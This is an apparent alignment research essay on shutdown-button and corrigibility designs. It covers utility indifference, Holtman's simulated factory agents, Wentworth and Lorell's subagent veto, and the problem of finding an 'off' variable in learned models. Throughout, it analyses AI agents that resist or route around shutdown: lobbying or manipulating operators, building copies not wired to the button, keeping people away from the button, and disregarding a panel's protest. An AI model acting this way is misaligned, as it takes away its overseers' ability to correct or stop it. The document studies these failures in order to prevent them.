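Suppose the agent makes paperclips, and people try to press the button in 10% of cases. Someone offers the agent a bet in which it receives 20 paperclips if a person tries to press the button and it stays up, and otherwise gives up one paperclip. When the die is *up*, the button always stays up, so the bet is worth 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 paperclips. When the die is *down*, the agent always loses a paperclip, but U_stop doesn't count paperclips. The agent therefore accepts. In reality the button almost always goes down when someone tries to press it, so the agent loses a paperclip almost every time. Anyone who knows how the button works can repeat the offer until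 the agent has no paperclips left.

The agent also ignores signs that people will press the button. In a small example, someone tosses a fair coin, the agent sees the result and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then people press the button if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if they press the button, and a staple is worth 2 if they don't. An agent that makes a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails earns 2.5 on average. But an agent that treats the button as independent of the coin always makes paperclips, since 3 is more than 2, and earns only 1.5 on average.

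Arguably, the designers asked for this, because the coin matters only through the button, which they told the agent to ignore. But people would also like an AI that sees a hand reaching for the button to begin a careful shutdown before it does further damage, without trying to influence whether the button is pressed. Taylor knew of a version that reacts to such signs, but it isn't reflectively consistent, meaning the agent would have reason to replace its own decision rule.

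### People who fight back

The other problem, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out to Taylor, is that people who push the button in the *up* cases see nothing happen and may try something stronger, such as bombs. Suppose again that people push the button in 10% of cases, and that if it fails, there is a 50% chance they will bomb the factory, which would lose the agent 1,000 paperclips. The agent's expected loss in the *up* cases is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50 paperclips, so it will give up as many as 50 to prevent the bombing, for instance by manipulating people beforehand. It can't yet tell an *up* case from an ordinary one, so it also manipulates people whose button works.

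Taylor thought that telling people not to use bombs after a failure was brittle and unrealistic. She attributed both problems to the agent ignoring nearly all of the real probability, which gives it strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. She wasn't sure any indifference method could avoid this.

In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) simulated a similar conflict. An agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps, and people can change its reward function through a terminal. At first, a petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car is worth 1. After the agent's sixth action, people decide they prefer electric cars and send a new function in which each petrol car is worth −2. At every step the agent can make ten petrol cars, ten electric cars, or nine petrol cars while lobbying people to wait. Each round of lobbying delays the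 change by L steps, so L measures the agent's lobbying power.

An ordinary agent, which is rewarded according to whichever function is current, lobbied in every run where L was above zero, but Holtman's agent, which plans as if its current function will last forever, never did.

Holtman then let the people attack the factory. If they send the new function and the factory still makes petrol cars for three more steps, they conclude that something has broken and destroy the petrol-car equipment. The attack never actually happens, because the terminal works and the agent switches to electric cars. But in the agent's plans the terminal has no effect, so it expects people to send the new function, see more petrol cars and attack. Delaying the change would delay the attack, so the agent lobbies the real people to delay it. In the simulations it did this when L was between 0.4 and 0.8.

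The rewards help to explain this range. The old reward function gives 20 for a step spent on petrol cars, 10 for a step on electric cars and 18 for a step of lobbying. A step of lobbying therefore gives up 2 and gains 10 for each step it delays the attack, so a weak lobbyist gains little or nothing. When L was 1 or more, the agent planned to wait until after the change and then keep persuading people to put off the attack. It never carried out this plan, because the real change gave it a new goal. Holtman finds it encouraging that the lobbying disappears as the agent becomes more powerful. But the result depends on late lobbying being as effective as early lobbying. If people were harder to persuade once angry, even a powerful agent might start early.

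To deter an agent from starting a fight it expects to win, designers could give the people in its planning world powerful weapons they don't really have. Holtman warns that this may make the terminal agent more dangerous, because the people in its plans already have a reason to attack. He finds it easier to combine this agent with the opposite edit, which hides some of people's real weapons from the planner. An emergency stop button on the terminal works like a hidden weapon, since the agent's plans leave out its effect.

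The agent also makes bad bets when it invests in the factory. In another simulation, it can stop production for one step to build machinery that raises its output from 10 petrol cars per step to 16. When it got this chance just before the change to electric cars, it built the machinery and never used it. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness". The ordinary agent invested only when it could at least break even before the change, although it also lobbied to delay the change.

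### Two subagents with a veto

John Wentworth and David Lorell keep Taylor's two interventions but replace her weighted sum with a negotiation. Their AI contains two subagents, each with its own goal and its own altered model:

- The working subagent maximises E[u_work | do(unpressed), observations].
- The stopping subagent maximises E[u_stop | do(pressed), observations].

The AI acts only if both subagents agree. If either vetoes an action, the AI takes a default action instead, such as doing nothing. Wentworth and Lorell expect the subagents to agree that the button's state will determine which of them controls the AI afterwards. Both should favor this agreement because each plans as if the button will certainly be in the state that gives it control.

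Until then, the AI may not do anything that is worse than the default by either goal. The working subagent might want to build a helper that ignores the button, but the stopping subagent would veto it if the helper made a proper shutdown harder. Under Taylor's sum, by contrast, a large enough gain in U_work could outweigh the loss in U_stop. Neither subagent believes anything can influence the button, so the AI should leave the button alone. Wentworth and Lorell were less confident of this claim than of the others.

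A commenter tested the claim with a lottery that the AI has already entered. If it wins, it gets a great many paperclips and control of the button. Three scenarios are equally likely:

| Scenario | u_work | u_stop |
|---|---|---|
| A: the AI loses, and people press the button | 0 | 0 |
| B: the AI loses, and people don't press it | 0 | 0 |
| C: the AI wins and controls the button | 6 | −6 |

The subagents have to agree in advance on whether the AI should press the button in scenario C. The next table gives the expected utilities when each subagent conditions on the button's state and when each intervenes on it.

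| Choice in C | Conditioning: working, stopping | Intervention: working, stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0, −3 | 2, −2 |
| Leave it up | 3, 0 | 2, −2 |

With conditioning, each subagent averages only over the scenarios that match its assumption. If the AI leaves the button up in C, the working subagent's average includes C, its best scenario, and the stopping subagent's average excludes C, its worst. Both gain 3, so they agree to keep the button up, although their interests in C are opposed. With an intervention, each subagent averages over all three scenarios whatever the AI does with the button, so neither has a reason to control it. The commenter accepted this answer.

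Conditioning can also lead to a cruder trick. An agent that conditions on the button staying up could wire it to go down whenever the factory does badly. Given that the button is up, the factory must have done well, so the agent expects excellent results without making any extra paperclips. Under do(unpressed), the wiring has no effect on the button, so the agent gains nothing from the trick.

The same commenter pointed out that the subagents have no interest in letting people reach the button. Both have bet everything on its position, so they want to read it accurately, and people could only interfere with that, for example by cutting a wire or blocking a camera. The subagents might agree to keep the button in a guarded vault full of sensors, with nobody inside. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say the AI wouldn't particularly care if its actions happened to kill the operators.

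Wanting an accurate reading helps by giving the subagents a reason to ensure that any copies of the AI can read the button too. But they lose this reason if the designers set the signal that reaches the AI instead of the button itself, because the subagents will then expect the right signal to arrive however they build the copies. They might leave out the receiver, and the copies would never learn of a real press.

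Because each subagent has a veto, each might try to destroy the other to get rid of it. If the default is to do nothing, the stopping subagent may veto everything unless its utility function rewards something better. The deal may also be too simple for a button that people could press on any of several days. The subagents might let the first day permanently decide how the AI behaves. The AI would then ignore the button from the second day on, when people have had more time to see what it does.

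Wentworth and Lorell's version for longer periods has a separate subagent for each time at which people might first press the button. A subagent that expects a press on the fifth day would have reason to veto a deal that ends on the first. But a subagent that expects an early shutdown might also block an investment that pays off only later. Wentworth replied that this depends on the subagent's utility function, since an investment that leaves the working subagent worse off may not affect the stopping subagent. Another objection is to using the method for more than shutdown. If every possible sequence of instructions needs its own subagent with a veto, the number of subagents grows exponentially, and one of them will almost certainly object to anything the AI proposes.

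The bad bets remain as well, since both subagents treat the button as independent of the person pressing it. Wentworth suggested adding a third subagent that uses the unaltered model and tries only to profit from the others' mistaken bets, which should correct the AI's overall probabilities. He didn't know whether it would also restore an incentive to influence the button. The proposal leaves open how designers would make "the button is pressed" mean the same thing to the subagents as to the operators.

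### Changing what people want

Another proposal intervenes on people instead of the button. Let B mean that someone presses the button and the AI shuts down, say within a minute, and let V be the AI's original utility function. The agent maximises

U = B_s + V_f

where B_s is the value of B if, counterfactually, a person tries to press the button, and V_f is the value of V if, counterfactually, nobody does. The agent can't gain by talking people out of a press, because both terms fix what people want. It does have a reason to keep the button working, because a broken button would reduce B_s. The design also removes Taylor's conflict from the plan, since in the world of V_f nobody wants to stop the AI and nobody reaches for the bombs.

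The proposal predicts some unwelcome behaviour. The AI might build an elaborate and invasive system to find out whether people want to press the button. It might also arrange to start again after shutting down, which would satisfy B and leave it free to pursue V.

To train such an agent, designers would need a world model with one part for physics and another for people's decisions, connected only through people's bodies. They could then create two versions of the model by replacing the part for decisions, one in which someone wants to press the button and one in which nobody does. They would train the AI in both, rewarding B in the first and V in the second. The AI's actions would never affect whether anyone wanted to stop it, so training would never reward it for influencing that wish.

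A critic replied that an intelligent system would notice that ordinary cause and effect explained everything it observed during this training except people's wish to stop it, which never depended on how it behaved. The system might infer that a hidden variable controlled both that wish and which goal counted. An easy way to find out the variable's value would be to frighten people and see whether they tried to press the button. If they didn't, the system could safely pursue V.

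The author answered that training would teach the AI to treat people's wish to stop it as an exception to its usual understanding of people. A neural network has enough capacity for such exceptions, and nothing in training would reward it for frightening anyone. The critic replied that natural selection never rewarded people for inventing condoms, but it did reward a general ability to solve problems, which people later used to invent them. Similarly, a system that learns to work out what is going on because this helps it make paperclips can apply the same skill to its operators.

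The critic also worried about what happens after training. In the real world, people's wish to stop the AI does depend on what it does. The AI would never have faced this situation in training, so its good behaviour in training would be weak evidence of what it would do next. The author admitted underestimating this problem, but thought it might matter little for a stop button, because the AI should shut down soon after someone tries to press it.

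The critic agreed that an AI would see no benefit in manipulating people if it assumed that their wish to stop it came from a random source outside its control. But anyone could win money from such an AI by betting that people will want to stop it as soon as it does something frightening. The critic also still doubted that this kind of training could produce the assumption.

This objection is most serious for a system whose habits come from training in altered worlds. A planner like Holtman's learns from the real world, so its safety doesn't depend on whether it notices anything. Its plans can still go wrong in the ways the car factory example shows.

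### Reading only the verdict

An agent that reads a verdict avoids most of these problems, because it uses the altered model only to estimate V_off and plans its actions with true beliefs. It refuses the bet on the button because it knows the button goes down when someone pushes it. It doesn't build machinery it will never use, and it understands what a hand moving towards the button means. In the model it plans with, people's controls work as well as the real ones, so it doesn't prepare for an attack that people would launch only if their terminal were dead. The people in the switched-off world might be confused or angry about a machine that won't start, but nothing the agent does can affect them.

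Because the agent's predictions are accurate, Thornley's theorem can also apply to it again, so it may have a reason to guard the button. If so, it can take a hand moving towards the button as a sign that it has to act soon.

The agent also treats live protest only as evidence about V_off. Suppose the chance of a cautious verdict is 0.306, as in the fault example. The action is worth 1 under the permissive utility function and −2 under the cautious one, so the agent acts only if the chance of a cautious verdict is below one third. The real panel now tells it to stop. The agent thinks the panel would protest with probability 0.9 if V_off were cautious and 0.2 if it were permissive.

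P(V_off = cautious | protest) = (0.306 × 0.9) / (0.306 × 0.9 + 0.694 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

The AI stops. If it had already studied the panel members so thoroughly that it put the chance of a cautious verdict at only 0.02, an equally informative protest would raise that chance to about 0.08. The action would still have an expected value of about 0.75, so the AI would go ahead while the panel objected. If the AI had predicted the protest with certainty, hearing it wouldn't change its estimate at all.

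Yudkowsky calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. An AI that is uncertain about its goal may accept correction because it can learn about the goal from people's instructions. Once it has learned everything people could tell it, it no longer has that reason to defer. If it is still uncertain, it can average over the possible goals and choose the best action itself.

A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's proposal thought this kind of deference was the right approach. An AI that cares about the real world has no reason to fool its own sensors, and it could treat the button as a sensor that shows when people have found a fault. The AI would learn nothing by pressing the button or tricking someone into pressing it. This is a good argument against tampering with the signal, but the AI could still disregard a signal it thinks it has already accounted for.

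The danger is greatest when the AI's model is wrong. Carey and Everitt discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design in which an AI helps a person whose values it must infer from their behaviour. The AI has an incentive to follow the person's instructions if they are optimal, but it may ignore them if the person is less rational or if its initial beliefs about the person's values were inaccurate. In the example above, the estimate of 0.02 might be the mistake the panel is trying to correct, but the AI uses that estimate to judge how much the panel's protest should count.

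The switched-off world makes this worse because it removes every effect the AI has had on people, including what they have learned by watching it. Suppose the AI does something nobody foresaw and the panel is horrified. The counterfactual excludes that horror because the AI's behaviour caused it, just as it excludes the effects of lobbying. In the switched-off world the AI has done nothing and the panel is calm, so V_off may still be permissive.

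Designers could require obedience to live instructions in both u_cautious and u_permissive, so that obedience is part of the agent's goal whatever the verdict. They would then have to specify obedience well enough that the agent couldn't satisfy it by controlling which instructions people give. They could also add Holtman's interlocks, but the agent would then leave its own stop button out of its plans, and it would make the bad investments again wherever a plan depends on whether someone stops the agent.

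## Finding the switch in a learned model

In the fault example, do(S = off) is easy to carry out because somebody wrote the model and labelled one of its three variables S. A learned model may consist of billions of unlabelled numbers. An intervention overwrites a variable, so do(S = off) has no meaning until some part of the model corresponds to S.

Under Holtman's definition, a piece of mathematics is a model of a particular world only after someone specifies how some of its variables relate to things people can observe there. *Stop button*, the post that proposed intervening on people's wish to press the button, similarly requires the model to be modular enough to contain an identifiable variable for that wish. The rest is easy, since the program just runs the model forward and resets that variable to the chosen value at every step. The post expresses uncertainty about how to make a learned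 model modular enough.

Designers therefore have to decide which thing in the world S stands for, and then find whatever represents that thing in the model.

### Four meanings of "off"

Suppose the AI runs on a server in a laboratory's basement and answers the panel's email. The designers want to know what the panel would decide on Friday if the AI had been off all week. They could mean any of the following.

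- *The physical switch.* They set the power switch on the server to off. The fans stop, and anyone who goes down to the basement can see why nobody is getting replies.
- *The signal.* They set the message that tells the program whether to run. The power switch stays on and the server's light stays green, but the program has halted.
- *Null outputs.* They replace everything the AI sends out with the null action, which is how Holtman's interlock agent stops. The server still reads the panel's email but never replies.
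- *Absence.* They remove the AI from the model altogether, so the basement is empty and there may be no panel either.

The panel meets a different situation each time, and this can change its verdict. As before, the probability of a fault is 0.011, and the panel is cautious with probability 0.8 if there is a fault and 0.3 if there isn't. Suppose also that a panel that wrongly believes the machine is faulty behaves as it would if the machine were faulty. No panel makes this mistake when the power switch is visibly off. Half of all panels make it when the switch is on but the program has halted, and nine in ten make it when the machine is plainly running but ignores everyone. The last column gives the value of the action that is worth 1 under the permissive utility function and −2 under the cautious one.

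| What the designers set | Chance of a cautious verdict | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Physical switch | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Signal | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Null outputs | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| Absence | No panel, so no verdict | Undefined |

The AI takes the action only if S is the physical switch. The size of these differences depends on the invented proportions, but some difference is likely whenever people can see the machine's state.

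The outputs are the easiest of the four to set because the programmers gave the predictor a slot for the agent's action. The signal is digital and probably has a sensor. Designers can use the power switch only if the model has learned that the switch exists and what it controls. To remove the AI, they would have to find and remove everything that exists because of it.

Designers could also set two of them at once, turning the power switch off and setting the outputs to null. If only the power switch is off, the modelled AI may go on sending email because the server has a backup battery or the model is wrong about the wiring. Setting the outputs to null prevents this, while the panel still sees a machine that is switched off.

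### Thousands of copies

Companies can run many copies of the same AI at once, so "this AI" could mean one copy or all of them. Suppose there are 30,000 copies, and one of them is working out its goal. If S refers only to that copy, the other 29,999 are still running in the switched-off world. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dealing with a panel member before the verdict, there is about a 95% chance that at least one does. V_off would then come from a panel that the AI has already talked to, which brings back the motive to lobby. Each copy would also refer to a different switched-off world, so the copies might end up with different goals.

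Switching off every copy avoids this, but the switch-off date matters even more than for a single machine. If all 30,000 copies stop on Monday morning, thousands of customers lose a service they rely on, and by Friday the panel is discussing the outage. If none of the copies ever started, there is no outage, but the model must recompute months of history for everyone who used them.

The switch also has to cover whatever the AI has set in motion. *Stop button* describes an outcome in which people press the button and the AI stops, but its drones keep going and eventually turn everyone into paperclips. This outcome scores high on both parts of the paper's proposed goal, because the shutdown part checks only that someone pressed the button and the AI itself shut down. A commenter added that the AI would have a positive incentive to build a copy that isn't wired to the button.

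### Matching sensor readings

Holtman's way of tying a model to the world uses sensors. An agent never sees the full state of the world, and its model stores states in a format chosen for efficiency, so nobody can compare the two directly. But both contain sensor readings. Let x_0 be the real state, m_0 the model's version of it, and x_1 and m_1 the states one step after the agent takes some action. The function sr extracts the sensor readings from a real state, and srp extracts the corresponding readings from a model state. The learning system is reasonable if

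sr(x_0) ≈ srp(m_0) and sr(x_1) ≈ srp(m_1)

with probability 1, for every state and every action.

This criterion grounds only the sensor readings. Holtman accepts that the rest of the model's state may be almost a black box. If one of the sensors is a voltmeter on the server's power line, designers can find "the voltmeter reads zero" in the model, but they can't find anything that no sensor measures.

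A reading can also stop matching what it measures. In Holtman's example, a sensor counts new paperclips and sends the number to the agent's computer, which stores it in an input register, a small piece of memory. The reward is the number in the register. If the model is accurate enough, the agent can raise this number by making paperclips, by altering the sensor, or by altering the computer to put higher numbers directly in the register. Defining S = off as "the voltmeter reads zero" has the same weakness, because the definition also covers worlds in which somebody has unplugged the voltmeter and the AI is running normally. The agent still can't gain by tampering with the real voltmeter, since V_off doesn't depend on it.

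The criterion also can't test the model's predictions about a switch-off, the situation that determines the goal, although it can test the model in many others. Holtman's readings are those that reach the agent's computer, and a computer that is off receives none. Designers would need a separately powered recorder that keeps running while the AI is off, and would have to add its data to the record before the next launch. A chance breaker would let them collect these recordings without waiting for something to go wrong.

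Null outputs, the easiest candidate, can also fail to affect the modelled world. An accurate model may include the agent's own computer, perhaps because the agent has read the design documents online. Holtman describes a predictor in which this modelled computer, rather than the action the planner supplies, drives the modelled machinery. The predictor fits past data perfectly because the real computer chose the past actions. But if designers set the action to null, the modelled computer still calculates and sends email, and the panel in the supposedly switched-off world still reads it. A giant table of what followed each recorded state has the same fault.

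Holtman's full criterion rules out both predictors because it covers every combination of state and action, including those that never occurred. Nobody can check them all, so the learning system needs another way to avoid such predictors. One way is to prefer simpler models, which counts against the giant table. Another is random exploration. If 100 of 10,000 recorded actions were random, a predictor that computes what the agent's program would have done will get many of those 100 wrong.

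Finding the switch is much easier if the model is readable. Holtman imagines a learned state that is a long list of physical objects, from electrons to apples and transistors, each with an estimated position, motion and orientation. Designers can then edit the list before the agent plans. They might add a strong barrier around the agent's computer instead of paying to build a real one. For a switch-off, they could take the list from just before the launch, find the server, and either flip its switch or delete it. But Holtman warns that some sensor inputs may cause the learning system to put objects in the wrong places, and editing an object that isn't really there doesn't switch anything off.

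### When numbers carry a variable

Most current learned models are neural networks, whose internal states are long lists of numbers called *activations*. The theory of *causal abstraction* defines when a simple causal model, such as the graph of F, S and V, correctly summarises a detailed one.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) uses the example of an election with 99 voters and two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for every vote. The simple model has only the total for each of three groups of 33 voters, plus the winner. A translation, τ, turns each detailed state into a simple one by adding up the votes. To test the simple model, someone chooses a change, such as running the first advertisement, and calculates its result in two ways. They first make the change in the detailed model, work out what happens and translate the result. They then translate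 the change itself and work out what happens in the simple model. The simple model passes if the two answers agree for every allowed change.

The list of allowed changes matters because some changes to the detailed model have no clear counterpart in the simple one. Running an advertisement makes sense in both, but forcing voter 3 to vote yes still leaves the total for that voter's group anywhere from 1 to 33. A change to the detailed model counts as an intervention on a variable in the simple model only if, after translation, it leaves exactly the same states possible as the intervention would.

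Suppose the detailed model has three copies of an AI, and the simple model has one variable, N, for the number running. Switching off all three is the intervention do(N = 0). Switching off only the first rules out N = 3 but leaves 0, 1 and 2 possible, so it neither sets N to a single value nor leaves N alone. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes such changes as only a partial intervention on the simple variable. If the simple variable is instead "at least one copy is running", switching off the first copy leaves both of its values possible, so in the simple model it is the same as not intervening.

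Beckers and Halpern also warn against merging detailed states that have different effects. If different values of X, Y and Z can have the same sum but lead to different outcomes, their sum isn't a good variable. "Off" fails this test in the basement example, because the probability of a cautious verdict was 0.31 for a server without power, 0.55 for a halted program and 0.75 for a silent machine. A model with a single value for all three doesn't have a well-defined V_off.

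Beckers and Halpern require two models to match under every setting of the background conditions, not just in their probabilities. Under an earlier definition, models that differ in important ways could count as equivalent because a convenient choice of probabilities hid the differences. Reading a verdict requires the stricter standard because the counterfactual concerns this particular panel and its random input, U_V, rather than panels in general.

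A variable may also be easy to measure but hard to set. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives the example of cholesterol. Medical records contain patients' levels, but it isn't clear how anyone would fix cholesterol at a chosen value. "How much the AI has influenced the laboratory" would be a poor choice for S for the same reason, whereas someone can set a power switch by hand.

### Swapping activations

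Beckers and Halpern's stricter definitions give each simple variable its own group of detailed ones. That rarely works for neural networks, where a concept is usually spread over many activations and each activation contributes to several concepts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to such cases by first translating the activations into new coordinates. Researchers then test the coordinates with an *interchange intervention*, which could also be used to test coordinates for the switch.

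1. Run the model on a situation in which the AI is off, and save the activations.
2. Run it on a situation in which the AI is on.
3. Translate both sets of activations into the new coordinates. Copy the coordinates that supposedly carry S from the first run into the second, translate back, and let the network finish its calculation.
4. Check whether the prediction changes as the graph of F, S and V says it should.

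Geiger and colleagues point out that, unlike people who study brains or economies, researchers who study a network can measure and set every number in it exactly, so they can test claims about its structure very strictly.

The swap can also show whether an edit works as an intervention or as conditioning. Because faults and switch-offs often occur together, a network may learn a single feature that means roughly "off, and probably faulty". Copying that feature into a run where the AI is on would also raise the predicted chance of a fault, and V_off could match its value under conditioning. Designers should therefore check F as well as V after the swap. If the switch has changed but the predicted chance of a fault hasn't, the edit has cut the arrow between them.

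Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2022, is the best-known case of editing a state that a network learned for itself. They trained it to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict each square's contents from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong on about a fifth of squares, and non-linear ones on less than 2%. The researchers next changed the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. Under the rules for the altered board, the network made about 2.7 errors per position without the edit and about 0.1 with it, even for boards that no legal game could reach.

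In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes do work when trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, which is what the network tracks. Researchers had trained the first probes to detect whether the disc was black or white. People looking for "the AI is off" could make a similar mistake. A network whose training data shows the AI mostly in conversations might represent it as the one who replies, and have no representation of the computer it runs on.

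### A test that almost anything can pass

If a linear search fails, researchers can try a more flexible translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can make the test worthless. With no limit on the translation, any network can be matched to any algorithm for the task it performs. The theorem has five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed;
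- no layer loses information about the input;
- every output can be reached from every layer;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network actually solves the task.

Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. They trained translations to make interchange interventions succeed, then measured how often the network's output matched the algorithm's after swaps on new examples. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of vectors and has to determine whether the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. The researchers tested whether it works out the two comparisons separately before combining them. With linear translations, the score fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the comparisons are easier to find in earlier layers. But with non-linear translations, the score was nearly perfect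 in every layer. The most flexible translation also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

They repeated this with Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models read about two friends, one of whom gives something to the other, and have to name the one who receives it. The proposed algorithm has an inner variable for the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn this task. Yet non-linear translations fitted the algorithm to models of every size, and scored 100% on models with random weights. The largest model starts to get the task right around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer translation scored almost perfectly from the start of training. Linear translations came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

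Sutter and colleagues describe the translation in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data. In practice, even the flexible translations scored only about 50% when the proposed algorithm copied the first vector and did everything else in one step. The researchers attribute this to the translations still not being flexible enough.

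Designers could find S in a model that doesn't represent whether the AI is on. The translation would supply the missing information, so every swap in the test set would work, but V_off would come partly from the translation. Testing on new examples wouldn't rule this out, because the random networks passed that test. It would help to run the same search on an untrained copy of the world model. If the switch turns up there too, the search hasn't shown that the trained model represents it. Designers can also prefer the simplest translation that works, since simpler ones succeeded as training went on in the Pythia experiments, but nobody has a principled rule for how simple it should be. Requiring linear translations avoids the problem only if the network stores the switch linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some concepts differently.

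### From a board square to a switched-off AI

A square on an Othello board is close to an ideal target. It has three possible states, the rules determine which one is correct, and every game supplies examples. Almost every prediction the network makes depends on that state, and the effect of an edit appears in the next move.

"This AI is off" has none of these advantages. The agent's own record contains few or no examples, and people can disagree about what counts as one. The effect that matters is a panel's decision days or weeks later, and no rulebook gives the correct V_off. Designers could check short-term effects, such as whether the model predicts that email goes unanswered, but passing those checks wouldn't show that the model predicts the panel's decision correctly.

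The model may not even represent the AI as part of the world. A model of a board game doesn't, because the network that predicts the moves isn't on the board. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) treats how an agent could use its observations to infer a universe that contains and computes that agent as an open problem. Without such a model, the AI is only the point where observations arrive and actions leave, so null outputs are the only kind of "off" available.

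Scarce examples also make it easy to find the wrong variable. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) retells a parable about a program meant to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did very well on test photographs but failed on new ones. The photographs with tanks had been taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny one, so the program had learned to recognise brightness. Similarly, if operators mostly switch an AI off at night, a probe for "off" may find the variable for "nobody is in the building". If the designers set that variable, the model would predict the panel's verdict in a world where the panel is absent. Chance breakers that switch the AI off at all hours would separate the two variables, just as photographing tanks in all weathers would have separated tanks from brightness.

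### When the model changes its categories

Even a correct identification of the switch may not last, because an agent that keeps learning can change its ontology, the set of variables and categories its model uses to describe the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as basic objects, in which case the old goal no longer has a clear meaning.

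Soares's example is an agent that makes diamonds. Its programmers find the atoms in its first model and write a tool that counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent later develops a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no carbon in this model, so the agent becomes indifferent between all outcomes in its best theory. Its behaviour then depends on the tiny probability that some other theory, in which carbon atoms are fundamental, is true.

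A verdict-reading agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it gives 99.9% probability to a new model in which the designers' tool can't find S, and 0.1% to the old one. The new model then yields no V_off. If the program averages only over the models that yield one, the old model determines the whole goal, although the agent is almost sure that the old model is wrong.

*Ontology identification problem*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses diamonds as its example because they can be defined precisely, which sets aside the difficulty of describing complex human values. The problem remains very hard. A power switch can also be defined precisely, but as with diamonds, the definition doesn't show where a new model represents it.

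De Blanc proposes translating states of the new model into states of the old one. Since both models describe the same reality, they should have a similar structure. His program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's behavior as closely as possible. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should then give nearly the same answer as using the new model directly. The two models' predicted sensor readings should also agree.

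He tried this on an agent that believes its corridor has four squares. The agent can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten runs translated the new squares as follows.

| New square | Old square |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.50, 3 with probability 0.50 |
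| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The goal therefore moves to the new right end, as expected. But the right end is easy to match because the agent can recognise it by sight. If the goal had been to stand on old square 2, standing on new square 3 would have half satisfied it.

"Off" could be hard to match between an early model and a later one. The early model might have only "on" and "off", while the later one distinguishes between an AI that is running, one that is cut off from the network, one paused in memory, one whose stored answers still go out to users, and one that nobody ever loaded. It is easy to match the running AI to "on" and the never-loaded AI to "off", but the three states in between are harder to place.

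An intervention makes this harder. To judge a state, the agent only has to translate it into the old categories, but to carry out do(S = off), it has to translate from the old categories and choose a state in the new model. De Blanc's reverse translation sends old square 2 to new square 2 with probability 0.72 and to new square 3 with probability 0.27. A switch translated this way would become a probability distribution over different kinds of "off", and the panel may react differently to each.

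De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. Soares suggests that an agent might instead go back to the original labelled examples and work out what they were examples of in its new model, but he thinks this needs new ideas to be usable. He also expects progress to depend on models with several levels of description. People seldom think about atoms when they talk about diamonds, and a model that kept a level for machines and switches while its lower-level physics changed might keep its S.

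Defining the goal by sensor readings avoids the shift, since the agent's sensors stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this approach for goals in general because designers care about the world, and a signal is only a stand-in that the agent may try to manipulate. A definition based on a voltmeter reading would still work if the model's physics changed radically, but it would also include worlds in which somebody has unplugged the voltmeter.

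Wentworth and Lorell leave open how to make their two subagents agree on what a pressed button looks like, how to make that match the operators' idea of one, and how to ensure that intervening on such an abstract variable changes what the designers intended. All of this would also have to hold as the subagents learn more. An agent that reads a verdict has only one planner, so it avoids the first problem, but it still faces the others.

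Designers could avoid the shift by keeping the frozen copy of the world model from just before launch and using only that copy to compute V_off. Its categories never change, so once they had found the switch in it, they wouldn't have to look again. But the agent would still plan with the newer model, and u_cautious and u_permissive would have to make sense in that model's categories. The frozen copy would also never learn more about the panel, and if the designers replaced it with a better one, they would have to find the switch again.

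## Finding the humans and their verdict in the switched-off world

Designers who can set the switch still have to find the panel's verdict in the resulting world. They can train a probe for the power switch on recordings of real machines that were on or off. But the panel's Friday meeting with the AI off never happens, so it leaves no minutes or votes to train on. The program has to identify the panel's members in a predicted state of the world, and then identify the act that counts as their decision.

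Even "the panel" is ambiguous. Suppose a member resigns over the failed launch, and the laboratory appoints a replacement. If the specification names five people, it still counts the member who left, who no longer hears the discussion. If it refers to whoever sits on the panel, it counts the replacement, which gives the person who makes appointments some influence over the AI's goal.

### Values that refer to things nobody sees

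People's values mostly concern things they infer rather than observe. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* illustrates this with an AI that learns what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. The person would much prefer a world without it, but the pictures don't show the difference, so the person ranks the two about equally. The AI would point out the genocide only if it already knew that the genocide mattered. If some pictures did show mass graves and the person ranked that world low, the AI might learn only that the person dislikes such pictures.

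Wentworth argues that human values are a function of *latent variables*, which a model infers from its data. These variables belong to the person's model of the world, and the AI's model may have nothing that corresponds to them. The person may never have estimated some of them, and the available data may not determine them. An ontology shift can cause the same kind of mismatch between an AI's old and new models, but here it exists from the start because the two models belong to different minds.

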